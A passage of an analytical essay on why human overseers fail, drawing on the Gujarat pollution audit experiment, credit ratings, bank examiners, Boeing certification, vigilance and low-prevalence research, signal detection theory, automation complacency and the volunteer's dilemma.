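Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings were over the limit, but auditors reported about 16 percent as over. Under the new system, the figures were about 39 and 33 percent. Assuming auditors never invented a violation, they reported roughly 35 percent of real violations under the old rules and 86 percent under the new ones. The auditors under the new rules came from the same pool of certified firms, so ability can't explain the lower rate under the old rules. Even if poor understanding caused every remaining failure, perfect understanding would have raised the reporting rate by a factor of at most 1/0.86, or 1.16, while changing the rules raised it by a factor of nearly 2.5.

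Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, which makes it possible to check whether the results changed only because better auditors joined the new scheme. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. That is about as close as field research gets to holding intelligence constant while changing incentives, although a firm may have sent different teams to different plants. The equivalent comparison using the colleges' readings found a difference in the same direction, but the sample was small enough that chance could explain it.

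The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where a plant exceeded it tenfold. An honest report therefore gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to cut pollution. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the economists capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

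### What the Gujarat experiment cannot separate

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund and its higher fee, the repeat readings, or the accuracy bonus. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some would work alone. For example, a higher fee without checks would pay auditors more without giving them a reason to measure anything.

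The bonus began only in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new system then jumped about a quarter of a standard deviation above its trend. This suggests the bonus mattered, although something else may have changed at the same time. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after the colleges made a surprise visit to one of their plants, so the checks probably mattered too.

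The package also addressed failures at two steps of the oversight chain, reporting and access. Some auditors may have known the true figure and reported a different one, while others didn't know it because they had never taken the sample. The new fee paid for sampling, and the checks penalized both failures. The distinction hardly matters to the case for enhancement, because more intelligent auditors would still have needed money for laboratory tests.

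A more serious limitation is that the auditors' task was intellectually easy. They had to take a sample by a standard method and compare a number with a legal limit. The experiment shows how much incentives matter when overseers are competent to do the job, but not what paying them to report honestly would achieve if nobody knew how to measure the pollution.

The results persuaded Gujarat's regulator, which adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. Relying mostly on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does, the economists tentatively estimated that their scheme cost $1,300 and produced $7,300 in benefits per plant. They could not name another audit market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor. AI companies also hire their own auditors.

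### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these judgments. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. Afterwards the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings rose, by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The rise occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in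 the bond market can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

The change was modest, and it has a more innocent explanation. A company that pays an agency may also show it confidential plans, and some of what the agency learns will be good news. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. The companies they rated more optimistically also tended to have higher profits later. If the new payment system gave the agencies better information, some of the higher ratings were deserved.

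Evidence from a later period makes it harder to explain everything this way. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises automatically, by amounts set in the contract, when the borrower's credit rating falls. Some downgrades raise the rate more than others. On a $2.25 billion credit facility that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, while the next downgrade, to A-, would have cost up to $225,000 a year. An agency that cared only about credit risk would ignore these differences in what a downgrade costs the borrower.

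Rating agencies were 26 percent less likely to downgrade a client in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade to the client was one standard deviation higher. The pattern held when Herpfer and Maturana looked at changes within a single loan, and it was stronger for clients who were likely to be more profitable for the agency. It also held after commodity prices collapsed, when the affected companies could hardly hide their trouble. Among companies with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default. Better information would have produced the opposite result.

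In the 2010s, S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over the ratings they had given to mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Issuers still paid the agencies for ratings, and Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies' behavior stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016, with no change after the settlements.

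### State and federal examiners at the same banks

American banks with a state charter are overseen by both a state and a federal agency. At many of them, as American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* explains, the two agencies alternate examinations, which take place every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size and condition. Because the law fixes the rotation, neither agency can choose to examine a bank when it is doing well.

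*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state examiners at the same banks, under the same rules. The sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, according to coauthor Seru's summary in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*.

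Banks with more lenient state examiners were later more likely to fall into severe distress, so at least some of the leniency was a mistake. The difference between state and federal examiners doesn't show this by itself, since the federal examiners may have been too harsh.

It is less clear that this was capture. An earlier version of the paper, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), attributed some of the differences between states to industry capture and to the characteristics of supervisory staff. A year later, Agarwal and colleagues instead explained that state regulators seemed to care more about the local economy, which suffers when a bank cuts back its lending, and that they had fewer staff and less money. The economists found no support for corruption, in which they included the hope of a job in the industry.

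A shortage of skilled examiners is partly a shortage of understanding, so it matters to the case for enhancement. A state that pays too little to attract good accountants might benefit from more capable ones, though it could get them by paying more. Concern for the local economy is a different problem, because a higher IQ does not remove the conflict for an examiner who knows that a bank is weak and that a downgrade will eliminate jobs in the county.

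### Boeing employees who certified a Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' own employees. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. An advantage of this arrangement is that Boeing's engineers know a new Boeing aircraft better than any government employee can.

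The 737 MAX had new software, known as MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total. The US House transportation committee wrote in its final report in September 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. The response time assumed in federal guidance was four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

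Boeing had a lot to gain from an uneventful certification. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The agency's engineers failed to understand the software largely because their information was scattered and incomplete, and Boeing had withheld some details. A more brilliant engineer might have noticed the gaps and asked for more, but the people who already knew about the ten-second test needed a safer way to report it.

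Delegating certification to manufacturers' employees doesn't usually end as it did with the 737 MAX. They have helped to certify American aircraft for decades, during which flying became extremely safe. Airlines and manufacturers lose passengers and money when aircraft crash, so they have a strong reason to want honest engineers, whereas a polluting plant in Gujarat has no comparable reason to want an honest auditor.

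### Officials with an eye on their next job

Many regulators later work for the companies they regulated, or for law firms that defend those companies. Critics call this the revolving door, and Fox's remark about military officers describes the usual worry that an official who hopes to be hired will go easy on future employers.

But the prospect of a job in industry may add to the reward for strict enforcement. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC needs lawyers who know how to win such cases, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill by winning them for the agency.

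deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, set out to see which effect was stronger. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. In an early version of the research, the lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more aggressive than their colleagues. They were more likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to name a chief executive as a defendant, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, also favored the idea that lawyers display their skill, but it reported some evidence of lawyers going easy to win favor.

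This is good evidence against the claim that the revolving door always weakens enforcement, but it covers only cases that reached court, so it would miss any inquiry that an official quietly closed. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, said in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* that his group had found former SEC employees in contact with current ones long before any litigation.

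The two settings also reward different behavior. A trial is public, so a lawyer who fights hard can impress law firms. Few outsiders know about a decision not to investigate, but the company that benefits may be one of them. The same ambitious lawyer might therefore be strict in court and lenient when deciding whether to investigate. Law firms may also prefer to hire people who were already aggressive, in which case the prospect of a job changed nobody's behavior. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive, which seems right.

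Ability has an ambiguous effect here. The most capable officials have the most skill to display, but also the best job offers to lose. A job offer is a cheap way for a company to pass on a benefit, because the company gets a useful employee for its money. In Tirole's terms, *k* is lower for a talented supervisor than for a mediocre one.

### Capture without a payment

James Kwak, an American legal scholar, described a kind of regulatory capture that needs no payment, which he called cultural capture. In a 2014 essay on the financial crisis, he argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to, or know socially. Before the crisis, many senior financial regulators had degrees from the same universities as the bankers they supervised and thought about markets in the same way. They respected the bankers who told them that new products spread risk safely.

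Kotz found no sign that financial ties had protected Madoff, but Madoff's status may have. He was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and a prominent figure on Wall Street. An unknown trader who credited his returns to "gut feel" might have faced more scrutiny.

The theory is hard to test because a regulator who agrees with a bank may have heard a good argument, and an outsider usually can't tell whether the argument or respect for the person making it persuaded the regulator. A shared background can also be useful, since someone who has never worked in finance may miss things that a former banker would spot at once.

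Cultural capture also calls for different remedies. Tirole's supervisor is hiding evidence, so a large enough reward will bring it out, but a regulator who sincerely thinks the bank is sound has nothing to hide. A bonus for reporting problems might encourage that regulator to look more closely, but the Gujarat remedy works best where a second reading can prove the first one wrong, and nobody can check a judgment about future house prices that way.

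Intelligence might help here. Kwak thought that cultural influence was strongest on complicated questions, where regulators cannot easily work out the answer and have to decide whom to trust. A regulator who could follow the mathematics of a mortgage security would rely less on the banker's reputation. But people in finance and technology gain status partly by being clever. A very clever regulator is more likely to have gone to university with the cleverest people in the industry, and may be especially pleased to be treated as their equal.

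Among Swedish audit partners, the evidence that a higher IQ helped was stronger for going-concern opinions than for restraining inflated accounts, which suggests that intelligence may improve an auditor's understanding more than their independence. A better test would repeat the Gujarat experiment with auditors who had taken an IQ test. If the high scorers falsified as many readings as their colleagues while the plants were paying them, and stopped when the central fund paid them instead, their intelligence would not have protected them from capture by money. Testing for cultural capture would need a different experiment, perhaps one that gave regulators the same argument from a famous banker and from a stranger.

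## Overseers who were tired, overloaded or bored

Better incentives made Gujarat's auditors far more accurate. But an honest, competent and well-paid inspector can still miss a fault because it is the end of a long day, or because the last 300 valves were fine. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the Second World War. One advantage of their experiments over disaster inquiries is that the experimenters plant the faults, so they know how many the participants missed.

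### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that its radar operators became less efficient as a watch went on, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps. Now and then the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to report it. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

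Anyone can understand a double jump, so poor understanding can't explain the result. Lack of effort doesn't explain it well either. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, notes that urging Mackworth's volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, which caffeine reduces. The basic cause is therefore unlikely to be a shortage of reasoning ability, although people with higher IQs do tend to hold their attention somewhat better.

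### Faults that hardly ever occur

Nearly everything an overseer checks may be fine. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases with something to find well below 1 percent in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to test how the rarity of targets affects accuracy. Volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when one bag in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

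Trained professionals have the same problem. Wolfe and two other colleagues tested specialists in reading mammograms on the same cancers under two conditions. The specialists missed 30 percent when cancer was as rare as it normally is in a clinic, but only 12 percent when it was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Since the images were the same, the specialists knew enough to recognize many of the cancers they missed. The comparison isn't perfect, because people taking a test may try harder than they do on a working day. Scientific American's essay on this research, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, suggested that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening.

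The effect may be even larger for the rarest targets. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 percent of cases, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in under 0.15 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that difference could be because players had less practice recognizing the rarest items.

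Some misses in these experiments are slips. After a long run of empty bags, people get used to answering "no" quickly and may do so before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. But alert people who make no slips may also miss rare faults because they require stronger evidence before reporting one.

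### Telling a fault from a non-fault, and deciding to report it

Signal detection theory separates these two things. Suppose an inspector scores every weld on a pipeline by how suspicious it looks. Scores for sound welds follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for faulty welds follow a curve of the same shape with a higher average, and the distance between the two averages is d-prime, written *d*′. A trained inspector with a good lamp has a higher *d*′ than a beginner working in the dark.

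The curves overlap, so the inspector also needs a threshold, *t*, and reports every weld that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then

share of faults caught = Φ(*d*′ − *t*)

share of sound welds wrongly reported = Φ(−*t*)

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the share of welds with faults. An inspector who wants to minimize the total cost of errors should report a weld when the odds that it is faulty, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. With these bell curves, that gives

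*t* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln[ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

Suppose faults occur in 1 percent of welds, the two errors are equally bad, and *d*′ is 2. The expression in square brackets is 99, its logarithm is about 4.6, and the threshold is 1 + 2.3, or 3.3. The average faulty weld scores only 2, so the inspector does not report it, and catches about 10 percent of faults overall.

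The table shows how the results for 10,000 welds, 100 of them faulty, change with *d*′ or the weight given to a miss. The last column gives the total harm, assuming that a missed fault does 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, whatever the inspector was told.

| *d*′ | Cost of a miss that the inspector works to | Faults caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
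| 2 | Same as a false alarm | 10 | 5 | 9,000 |
| 3 | Same as a false alarm | 49 | 12 | 5,100 |
| 2 | 100 times a false alarm | 84 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 100 times a false alarm | 93 | 670 | 1,300 |

The inspector in the first row misses 90 percent of the faults without being lazy or dishonest. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this is the best the inspector can do, and passing every weld would be only slightly worse. Sharper discrimination raises the share of faults caught to 49 percent. Treating a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm raises it to 84 percent with no improvement in discrimination, because the threshold falls from 3.3 to about 1.

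So sharper discrimination helps, but higher stakes can help more. With higher stakes, though, about 16 percent of sound welds trigger an alarm, and 19 of every 20 alarms are false. An office without the staff to check every alarm will soon start ignoring them. Raising *d*′ to 3 as well cuts the false alarms by more than half. This is a good argument for more capable overseers where stakes are already high, although training and better instruments also raise *d*′.

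The calculation assumes that people set the best threshold for the stakes they face, but in practice they adjust to those stakes only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, offering larger rewards for rare targets than for common ones helped people find the rare ones quickly and accurately, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Mackworth's attempts to urge his volunteers on suggest that telling people a target is important may do very little. An inspectorate may have to use feedback and consequences to make its staff feel the stakes, so its incentives can affect what honest staff notice as well as what dishonest staff hide.

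### What gets worse during a long watch?

Psychologists still disagree about which part of this process deteriorates during a long watch. A person may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, may raise the threshold for reporting a signal, or may stop looking for a while. *Beyond detection rate* warns that the share of signals caught is not enough to tell such causes apart.

Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis that pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. It found an average loss of 0.71 in discrimination, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, which is a fairly large effect by psychology's usual standards. Critics later objected that people in these tasks raise so few false alarms that the false-alarm rate can hardly fall further. If people then require stronger evidence before reporting a signal, hits fall while false alarms stay near zero, and the standard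 formulas wrongly show a loss of discrimination.

The critics tested their objection by asking people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added the names of other creatures, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When they compared responses to only the targets and these lures, the threshold still rose over time, but discrimination did not get worse. Another team reanalyzed data from a large study of a different task and found that the apparent loss of discrimination came from periods when people did not respond at all. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some of the measured losses are illusory but that dismissing them all would be wrong. They doubt that a single explanation will cover every case.

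One proposed explanation is that people start a watch expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. This can happen without fatigue. A rest might not help these people much, because signals will be just as rare afterward, though someone who is daydreaming probably does need a break.

### Restaurant inspectors late in the day

Watching a pointer for two hours is much duller than most inspection work. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel (2020) tested whether attention also fails in an ordinary job, food inspection. An earlier version, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), describes the data: 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, a county in Illinois and a county in New Jersey.

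Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same business at different points in the working day. This removes the effect of lasting differences in inspectors' ability or kitchens' cleanliness. The inspectors also had limited freedom to choose the order of their visits. *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports that each additional hour an inspector had spent inspecting that day reduced the number of violations cited by 3.73 percent, or about 11 percent after three hours. This is good evidence that something other than intelligence limits what inspectors report.

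Haste was part of the cause. Each hour an inspector had already worked that day made the next inspection about 3 percent shorter. But inspectors also cited fewer violations per hour as the day went on, which suggests that fatigue mattered too.

Inspectors cited 5 percent fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, and about 10 percent fewer when it was likely to overrun by more than an hour and a half. They finished these visits faster but cited violations at nearly the same rate while they were there. Ibanez and Toffel reasonably conclude that the inspectors wanted to get home. That is an incentive problem, but someone reading the official record would see only a shorter list of violations.

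Inspectors seemed to cut back mainly on citing the less dangerous violations. The prospect of finishing late had no clear effect on citations for critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness. Each hour an inspector had already worked reduced citations for critical violations by 2.9 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for other violations, and the smaller figure could more easily be due to chance.

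Inspectors were also influenced by the business they had just visited. Each violation they found there raised the number they cited at the next business by about 1.7 percent. If the first business had clearly deteriorated since its previous inspection, the next received about 8 percent more citations. This looks like a mild version of the rarity effect, since inspectors who have just found problems expect more of them. Ibanez and Toffel think an inspector's bad mood after an unpleasant visit may also carry over.

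These effects are small compared with the change that new rules produced in Gujarat. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that removing the effects of the daily schedule and doubling the effects of bad previous visits would raise citations by 11 percent. But their method can detect only lapses in attention that vary with the schedule. If inspectors overlook a third of violations even on their first visit of the morning, the estimate leaves those violations out.

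As an illustration, Ibanez and Toffel also estimate in the supplement that 11 percent more citations would reduce hospitalizations for foodborne illness by 44 percent across the United States. They acknowledge the uncertainty, but the estimate is hard to believe, since people also catch such illnesses from food they prepare at home. The figure comes from research on Los Angeles restaurants that had to display their hygiene grades, and this requirement may have improved their kitchens in ways that extra citations would not.

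### Too many places to inspect

Florida's administrative rules required three inspections of each restaurant a year, but the state did not have enough staff to do them. Jin and Lee (2014) report in *A Tale of Repetition* that between 20 and 40 percent of restaurants received only one regular inspection a year.

In *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement*, Tchuente (2026) looked for the point at which this kind of overload begins. The study compared US Food and Drug Administration inspections with the number of local food businesses across counties and years. Beyond a certain number of businesses, serious findings rose, while inspection effort per business leveled off or fell. This pattern fits an agency without enough time for inspections, but counties with many food businesses may also have riskier ones, and comparing counties can't fully separate the two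 explanations.

A cleverer inspector who worked faster would relieve some of this shortage, but so would a second inspector. Company directors who sit on several boards are similarly short of time.

### A gorilla in the lungs

Even an overseer with plenty of time may miss something obvious while looking for something else. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Vo and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, the small lumps that can be an early sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

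None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla, so expertise did not cause this blindness. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, however, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They regard this as a sign of skill, because experts learn to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the comparison.

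That defense is fair, since radiologists have no medical reason to look for a gorilla. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five papers on the subject in radiology, includes experiments with real medical findings, such as a large breast mass. In 2021 Lauren Williams and colleagues reported that about two thirds of radiologists missed such a mass in a chest scan when their task was to look for lung nodules. Only about 3 percent of other radiologists, who were told to look for a broader range of problems, missed it.

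The Madoff examiners had a similar problem, because they were following a plan to look for front-running. Better instructions can prevent some failures like this with almost no extra effort, if someone can say in advance what else might be wrong. They are less useful against faults that nobody has imagined.

### Machines that are nearly always right

Automation gives more people jobs like the one Mackworth's volunteers did. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may increase rather than eliminate problems with its human operators. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator spends most of the day watching a process work properly and rarely runs it by hand. When the automation fails, the operator may be slow to notice and out of practice.

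In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People with no other task caught most of the faults even when the system's reliability was constant, so the volunteers who caught only a third could recognize the faults but had stopped checking for them.

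Psychologists call this poor checking of a trusted machine complacency. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or even against contrary evidence. A pilot with automation bias might shut down a healthy engine because a warning system reported a fire, even though every other instrument looked normal. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research on both problems and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

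Signal detection theory suggests another reason why a reliable machine is hard to check. Suppose the faulty 1 percent in the earlier example are errors by a machine, and engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, so it errs in 0.1 percent of cases. If *d*′ is still 2 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold rises to about 4.5, and the human checker catches less than 1 percent of errors instead of 10 percent. The system is much safer, because only about 10 errors in 10,000 cases get through instead of 90. But the checker contributes almost nothing to that safety, and a company that counts human review as a second layer of protection is mostly counting the machine's reliability twice. People who approve the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, may end up in the same position.

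### What helps

Some of the best field evidence supports rotating inspectors among sites. Jin and Lee studied 426,831 inspections of Florida restaurants between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 27 percent more violations than inspectors who had been there before. Part of the difference arose because inspectors care about different things and restaurants learn to please the one they know. After adjusting for inspectors' differing standards, a new inspector still reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that new inspectors pay closer attention. They doubt that capture explains the difference, because fines were rare and small, and a separate branch of the agency set them.

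Similarly, in Ibanez and Toffel's data, inspectors cited about 11 percent fewer violations on return visits than on their first visit to the same business. But the return visits lasted about 8 percent longer, so inspectors were not simply rushing through familiar kitchens. They may have spent the extra time talking to the staff or rechecking earlier problems.

About 27 percent of the Florida inspections involved a new inspector. If all of them had, Jin and Lee's estimates imply that inspectors would have reported roughly a tenth more violations overall. Rotating inspectors also has a drawback, as rotating audit partners does, because some faults are visible only to someone who knows how the place normally runs.

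Laboratory evidence for breaks is strong, but evidence from real workplaces is weaker. Ibanez and Toffel found no clear effect of breaks during the working day, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful one. Food inspectors travel between visits, which may already give them some of the rest that Mackworth's volunteers lacked. Limiting inspections per day, or spreading them more evenly over the week, is probably a better way to reduce inspectors' fatigue, and inspectors told Ibanez and Toffel that agencies could often do this at no extra cost. For people who monitor machines, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists occasional returns to manual control among the known ways to prevent complacency.

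Another remedy is to plant test cases among the real ones, such as an image of a gun in the X-ray of a harmless bag. This makes targets less rare, lets the employer give feedback, and shows how many targets the staff miss. The results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would. The extra false alarms are worth accepting only if a miss would do serious harm.

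*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Research on the remedy continues, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect of rarity as particularly stubborn. Planting cases is also much easier with images than in factories, where someone would have to damage equipment, such as a valve.

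Better targeting may offer the largest gains. Ibanez and Toffel cite research showing that customers' online reviews can predict the results of restaurant inspections, and that agencies find more problems when they use the reviews to choose where to inspect. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a US workplace-safety program that had chosen some of its inspections at random, so they could measure the effect of an inspection. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They estimated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used statistical predictions to choose the workplaces.

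Targeting also makes faults more common among the cases overseers see. With *d*′ at 2 and equal costs of error, an inspector catches 10 percent of the faults when 1 percent of the welds they see are faulty, and 46 percent when 10 percent are. Raising *d*′ from 2 to 3 while the fault rate stays at 1 percent has a similar effect, increasing the share caught to 49 percent. An agency that targets this way still needs to make some visits at random, to discourage firms from learning how to stay off the list and to find the kinds of fault its predictions leave out.

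## Boards and agencies where nobody acted on the warning

An inspector who finds a fault still needs somebody to act on it. In most organizations several people could, which can make each of them less likely to do so. This effect is called diffused responsibility.

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to respond to an emergency when they think others know about it too. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom until they heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure, which was actually a recording. Among students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. That fell to 62 percent when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31 percent when they thought four others were. If real groups behaved like this, with each person deciding independently, the chance that at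 least one person would help would be about 85 percent whether there were one, two or five listeners.

### A game that clever people also lose

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which perfectly rational people fail in the same way as the students, so this kind of failure can happen without confusion or panic.

Suppose *n* directors have all learned of a fraud. Each gains *b* if anyone reports it, and whoever reports it loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Each decides without knowing what the others will do. Reporting the fraud leaves a director better off if nobody else reports it, and worse off otherwise.

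If all the directors follow the same strategy, each must keep quiet with some probability *q*. Reporting yields *b* − *c*. Keeping quiet yields *b* unless all *n* − 1 colleagues keep quiet too, so on average it yields *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)), where ^ means "to the power of". In equilibrium the two are equal, because otherwise every director would prefer the better one. That gives

*q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*

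chance that nobody reports = *q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If reporting a fraud harms the director who reports it a fifth as much as it benefits each director, a lone director always reports it. With two directors, each has an 80 percent chance of reporting, and both keep quiet 4 percent of the time. With ten, each has only a 16 percent chance of reporting, and all ten keep quiet about 17 percent of the time.

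Every director in this game understands the fraud and calculates the odds correctly, so cleverer directors would not change the result. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that larger groups still fail more often if people volunteer anonymously and only one volunteer is picked to act.

Real directors may not all understand the warning, and intelligence might help with that. To check, we can extend the game so that each director independently has some chance of understanding the warning, and only those who understand it can report it. The table gives the chance that nobody reports, with *c*/*b* still at 0.2.

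| Number of directors | Each has a 10% chance of understanding | 30% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% | 4% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 13% |
| 10 | 35% | 17% | 17% |

Better understanding makes an enormous difference to a lone director. In a group of ten, raising it from 30 to 90 percent makes none, because each director who understands the warning then has more reason to expect that a colleague has understood it too, and reports it less often. The extra understanding goes entirely into extra reliance on others. (The calculation assumes that the directors know how perceptive their colleagues are and cannot simply ask them what they have seen.)

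The table also suggests that two overseers are better than ten when a danger is easy to recognize, but that a larger group is worth having when the danger is hard to recognize, because a lone overseer will usually miss it. An organization can get both benefits by letting many people look and making one named person responsible for acting on what they find.

Experiments support only half of Diekmann's prediction. In a 2017 study, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased, contrary to the theory. The economists explain that people's choices are partly random, so somebody in a big enough group is likely to volunteer. Extra overseers therefore probably add some safety, though less than their number suggests.

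### Enron's directors

Enron, a Texas energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used complicated deals with affiliated companies to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than a million pages of documents and on interviews with 13 past and present directors.

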